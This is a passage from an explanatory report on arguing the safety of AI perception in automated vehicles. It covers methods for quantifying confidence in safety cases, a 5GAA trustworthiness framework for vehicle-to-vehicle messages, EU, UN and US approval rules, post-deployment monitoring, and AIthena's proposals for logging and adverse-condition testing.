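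Developers can reduce the bias by paying outside reviewers to look for flaws in the argument, and they can check how thorough the reviewers are by planting flaws in it. If the reviewers find 7 of 10 planted flaws and 21 real ones, a rough estimate is that the argument had 30 real flaws and 9 remain. This estimate is probably too low, because planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

### Putting a number on confidence

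In several methods, the reviewer gives a value to each item of evidence and specifies how the claims depend on one another, and software then calculates how strongly the reviewer should believe the top claim.

Diemert and Weber compare three of these methods. Hobbs and Lloyd use a Bayesian network, in which each item of evidence gets a probability. Idmessaoud and colleagues use Dempster-Shafer theory, the approach applied earlier to conflicting sensors. Their method requires the reviewer to rate both how acceptable each item is and how sure they are of that judgment. Certus, which Diemert and Weber developed, replaces numbers with nine verbal levels from "reject" to "certain".

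The result depends heavily on how the reviewer combines the claims. In Hobbs and Lloyd's method, a claim that needs all its supporting claims can use a rule called NoisyAND. If the supporting claims are independent and there is no other source of doubt, the rule gives

belief in the claim = product over supporting claims i of [1 − w_i × (1 − p_i)]

where p_i is the belief in supporting claim i and w_i is the share of belief lost if that claim alone is false.

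Suppose a reviewer has a belief of 0.95 in the model claim, helped by convincing saliency maps, and 0.95 in the data claim. The belief in the sensor claim is only 0.10, because spray often blinds the cameras and the lidar together. If all three claims are essential, each weight should be 1, and the result is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.09

To save reviewers time, Diemert and Weber suggest that software could set the weights to 1/n by default, where n is the number of supporting claims. With three claims and weights of one third, the same beliefs give

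0.983 × 0.983 × 0.70 = 0.68

This is almost the same as 0.67, the simple average of the three scores. The convenient default lets the other two claims outweigh an essential one. Any score that adds up points for explainability, data and sensors has the same flaw, because a clear explanation and a well-documented dataset can't help a car detect someone its sensors don't capture. Reviewers should set a minimum for each essential claim before they combine the scores.

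Practitioners often object that these methods take too much work. Diemert and Weber estimate the effort for an argument with about 350 claims and items of evidence:

| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |

The average case assumes that reviewers can use default settings for four out of five steps. The hours also depend on assumed times of 5 minutes for each decision about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how claims combine. The Dempster-Shafer method takes twice as long mainly because it requires two decisions about each item of evidence. Diemert and Weber call the timings rough illustrations, and five minutes is far too short to judge a report on 750,000 encounters. Entering the numbers would still be a small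 part of the work of a safety case, but two competent reviewers may enter different numbers, which is a harder problem.

The calculation can still help reviewers find weak points. A reviewer can lower the belief in one item of evidence and, if belief in the top claim falls sharply, examine that item next. Using the final figure to decide whether the system passes is harder to justify, because a team can raise the figure by changing a weight.

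### Required and actual trustworthiness

A related idea is to set the required level of trustworthiness in advance and compare it with the actual level while the car is driving. *A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025), published by 5GAA, an association of car and telecommunications companies, applies this to messages between vehicles. When a car receives a warning that the vehicle ahead is braking hard, a digital signature can prove who sent the warning but not that it is correct.

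The framework uses subjective logic, which divides each opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. With r positive and s negative pieces of evidence,

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

In 5GAA's example, two of three checks on the other car's position data are positive and one is negative, which gives a belief of 0.4, a disbelief of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.4. Combining this with the other car's opinion of its own sensor produces an actual level of 0.66, 0.11 and 0.23. The required level, which engineers derive from a risk analysis, is a belief of at least 0.52, a disbelief of at most 0.175 and an uncertainty of at most 0.40. The actual level meets all three conditions, so the car may brake in response to the message.

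Separate limits improve on a single score because strong belief can't make up for too much disbelief, and a lack of evidence counts differently from evidence against the claim. But within an opinion, passed checks can still mask a failed one, since the example counts each check equally. If the sender's software failed the check that it runs in isolation from other programs but the other two checks passed, the position data would still qualify. 5GAA notes that engineers could give the checks different weights. In another passage, apparently by mistake, it suggests full braking when only the isolation check fails and half braking when all three checks pass.

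The manufacturer also influences how strict the test is by choosing the baseline. The required belief of 0.52 comes from a medium risk level and a baseline of 0.2. With a baseline of zero, the same risk level would require a belief of only 0.40. 5GAA describes using its method for safety, rather than security, as experimental.

### Who reviews the argument now

In the European Union, a national authority must approve a type of automated vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, and Regulation 2022/1426 sets out the procedure for fully automated ones. Assessors examine the safety documentation, audit how the company manages safety and test the vehicle. The manufacturer must describe the sensors and the ODD. However, the regulation sets no minimum coverage for training data and no test for explanations, so the manufacturer decides how to argue those points.

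The United Nations forum for vehicle rules planned to adopt a regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026. Such regulations take effect no earlier than six months after governments are notified, so this one would not be in force in late 2026 even if adopted on schedule. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit, tests and monitoring in use, and leaves manufacturers to choose most of their evidence about learned models. Wijbenga and colleagues point out that the older UN regulation on automated lane keeping doesn't mention AI.

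The EU's AI Act is more specific, with requirements for high-risk systems that cover the quality of training data, automatic logs, robustness, and information that helps users interpret the output. These requirements apply only indirectly to vehicles that need type approval. The European Commission has to take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components. Wijbenga and colleagues describe this link, but they also write as if carmakers already had to meet the requirements. CCAM's *Trustworthy AI for automated mobility*, a summary of AIthena, likewise presents the project's assessment framework as a way to verify compliance with the Act. For a carmaker, the framework is closer to preparation for rules the Commission has yet to write.

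Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For vehicles, the more important date is when the Commission puts the requirements into type-approval law.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no federal authority approves the safety case beforehand. Under a standing order last revised in June 2025, the road-safety regulator NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, the most serious within five days. The reports describe the crash, but they don't have to include evidence that the training data were adequate or that perception worked.

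The JRC argued in 2022 that independent, external auditors must examine autonomous vehicles. It said the main obstacle is giving auditors enough access without exposing trade secrets. Accident victims and insurers would need much the same access and expertise to prove a car was at fault, so the JRC suggested making the manufacturer prove it wasn't.

### After approval

Traffic, weather and sensors change after a car goes into service, so developers have to keep checking the argument. Counting dangerous misses is too slow to be the only check. Suppose 1,000 taxis each drive 200 miles a day and must brake for a pedestrian once every 100 miles. The fleet would have 2,000 of these encounters a day and, at the permitted rate, one dangerous miss every 125 days. If a bad update made dangerous misses ten times as frequent, the fleet would have one every 12 or 13 days, and engineers might not notice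 a pattern until several had happened.

More frequent events give an earlier warning. Suppose the lidar detector normally fails to report 2% of the pedestrians that the camera detector reports, or 40 a day. The daily count would usually vary by chance between about 28 and 52, so a rise to 3%, or 60 a day, would stand out almost immediately. Because this check can't reveal people whom both detectors miss, staff also need to label a random sample of recordings.

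Engineers should review the argument after each incident. If an automated taxi's perception system reports a cyclist's trailer late, they need to identify which claim was wrong, add a defeater to it and look for other claims that depended on it. Otherwise they may fix the software and leave the same error in the safety case.

Changes made by the developer need similar treatment. The table gives some examples for the taxi:

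| Change | Evidence now in doubt | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| New network weights | Recall, calibration and alarm thresholds | Old test set and new recordings, with results for each condition |
| New model of lidar | Joint misses, training data and timing | The same pedestrians recorded with both lidars |
| Planner drives closer to parked cars | The distance at which perception must report people | Simulated and staged cases of people stepping out |
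| Service in a new city | Data coverage and the mix of conditions | A labelled sample of local recordings before driverless service |
| Replacement camera of the same model | Alignment | Comparison with reference targets and the other sensors |

In all but the last case, the developer also has to justify carrying over the driving record that supports the reliability claim. Existing law gives little guidance on how to do this. Wijbenga and colleagues note that the UN regulation on software updates requires manufacturers to identify the systems an update could affect, but not to analyse how it might change the behaviour of a learned system. A manufacturer could comply by listing perception as affected, without measuring whether the new version fails to detect children more often. The JRC says that any substantial change to an AI component that may alter the vehicle's behaviour must meet all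 the relevant requirements and may need retesting, which leaves open what counts as substantial.

### What AIthena wants regulators to require

Wijbenga and colleagues recommend that regulators require safety-critical perception systems to log their uncertainty and explanations, much as an event data recorder stores a car's speed before a crash. The storage needed depends on how detailed the log is. Position, size and uncertainty values for 50 objects might take 4 kilobytes per frame, or about 0.14 gigabytes an hour at ten frames a second. CMT, the lidar-camera detector examined earlier, has 56,400 tokens, so storing a two-byte attention weight for every pairing of a token with one of the 50 objects would take about 200 gigabytes an hour. Combining the weights into one map, with one byte per token, would reduce this to about 2 gigabytes an hour.

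The JRC has warned about the bandwidth and storage that continuous logging needs. A car could overwrite the detailed log every 30 seconds and save it only after a collision, hard braking or an alarm. But a missed pedestrian may not trigger any of these, so the car should also save some periods at random. The log needs to include low-confidence candidates too, because CMT's attention maps leave them out and one of them may be the person the car missed. Logging uncertainty for every frame takes little enough bandwidth and storage to require now. Instead of requiring attention maps, it would make more sense to require the sensor data around an incident and the exact software version, so that investigators can compute the maps later.

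The second proposal is to require Model Cards and Data Cards across the supply chain. This would help a carmaker that buys a detector from another company and knows little about its training. Filling in a card takes little work if software can extract the figures. However, a legal duty to do so won't stop suppliers from leaving out weaknesses or making mistakes like those in the Siemens card. Wijbenga and colleagues separately recommend that companies store every version of their datasets and make them accessible to authorities. This would cost more and raise privacy problems, but it would let an auditor check a card against the data.

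Their proposal to require tests under adverse conditions is the best supported, because the detectors' results differed so much on MultiCorrupt's corrupted recordings. It could also be the most expensive. Testing ten conditions at three levels of severity, with 300 pedestrians at each level, would require 9,000 staged encounters, or 750 hours on a test track at five minutes per encounter. Simulation would reduce the cost if the developer showed that the simulated results matched those from a sample of the track tests.

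Wijbenga and colleagues don't specify the conditions or a pass mark, and CCAM lists harmonised assessment procedures among the remaining challenges. Regulators would also have to keep some of the tests secret. If developers know all 30 combinations in advance, they can train for exactly those, and a detector that passes at a visibility of 50 metres in artificial fog may still fail in real fog with wet snow on the lens.
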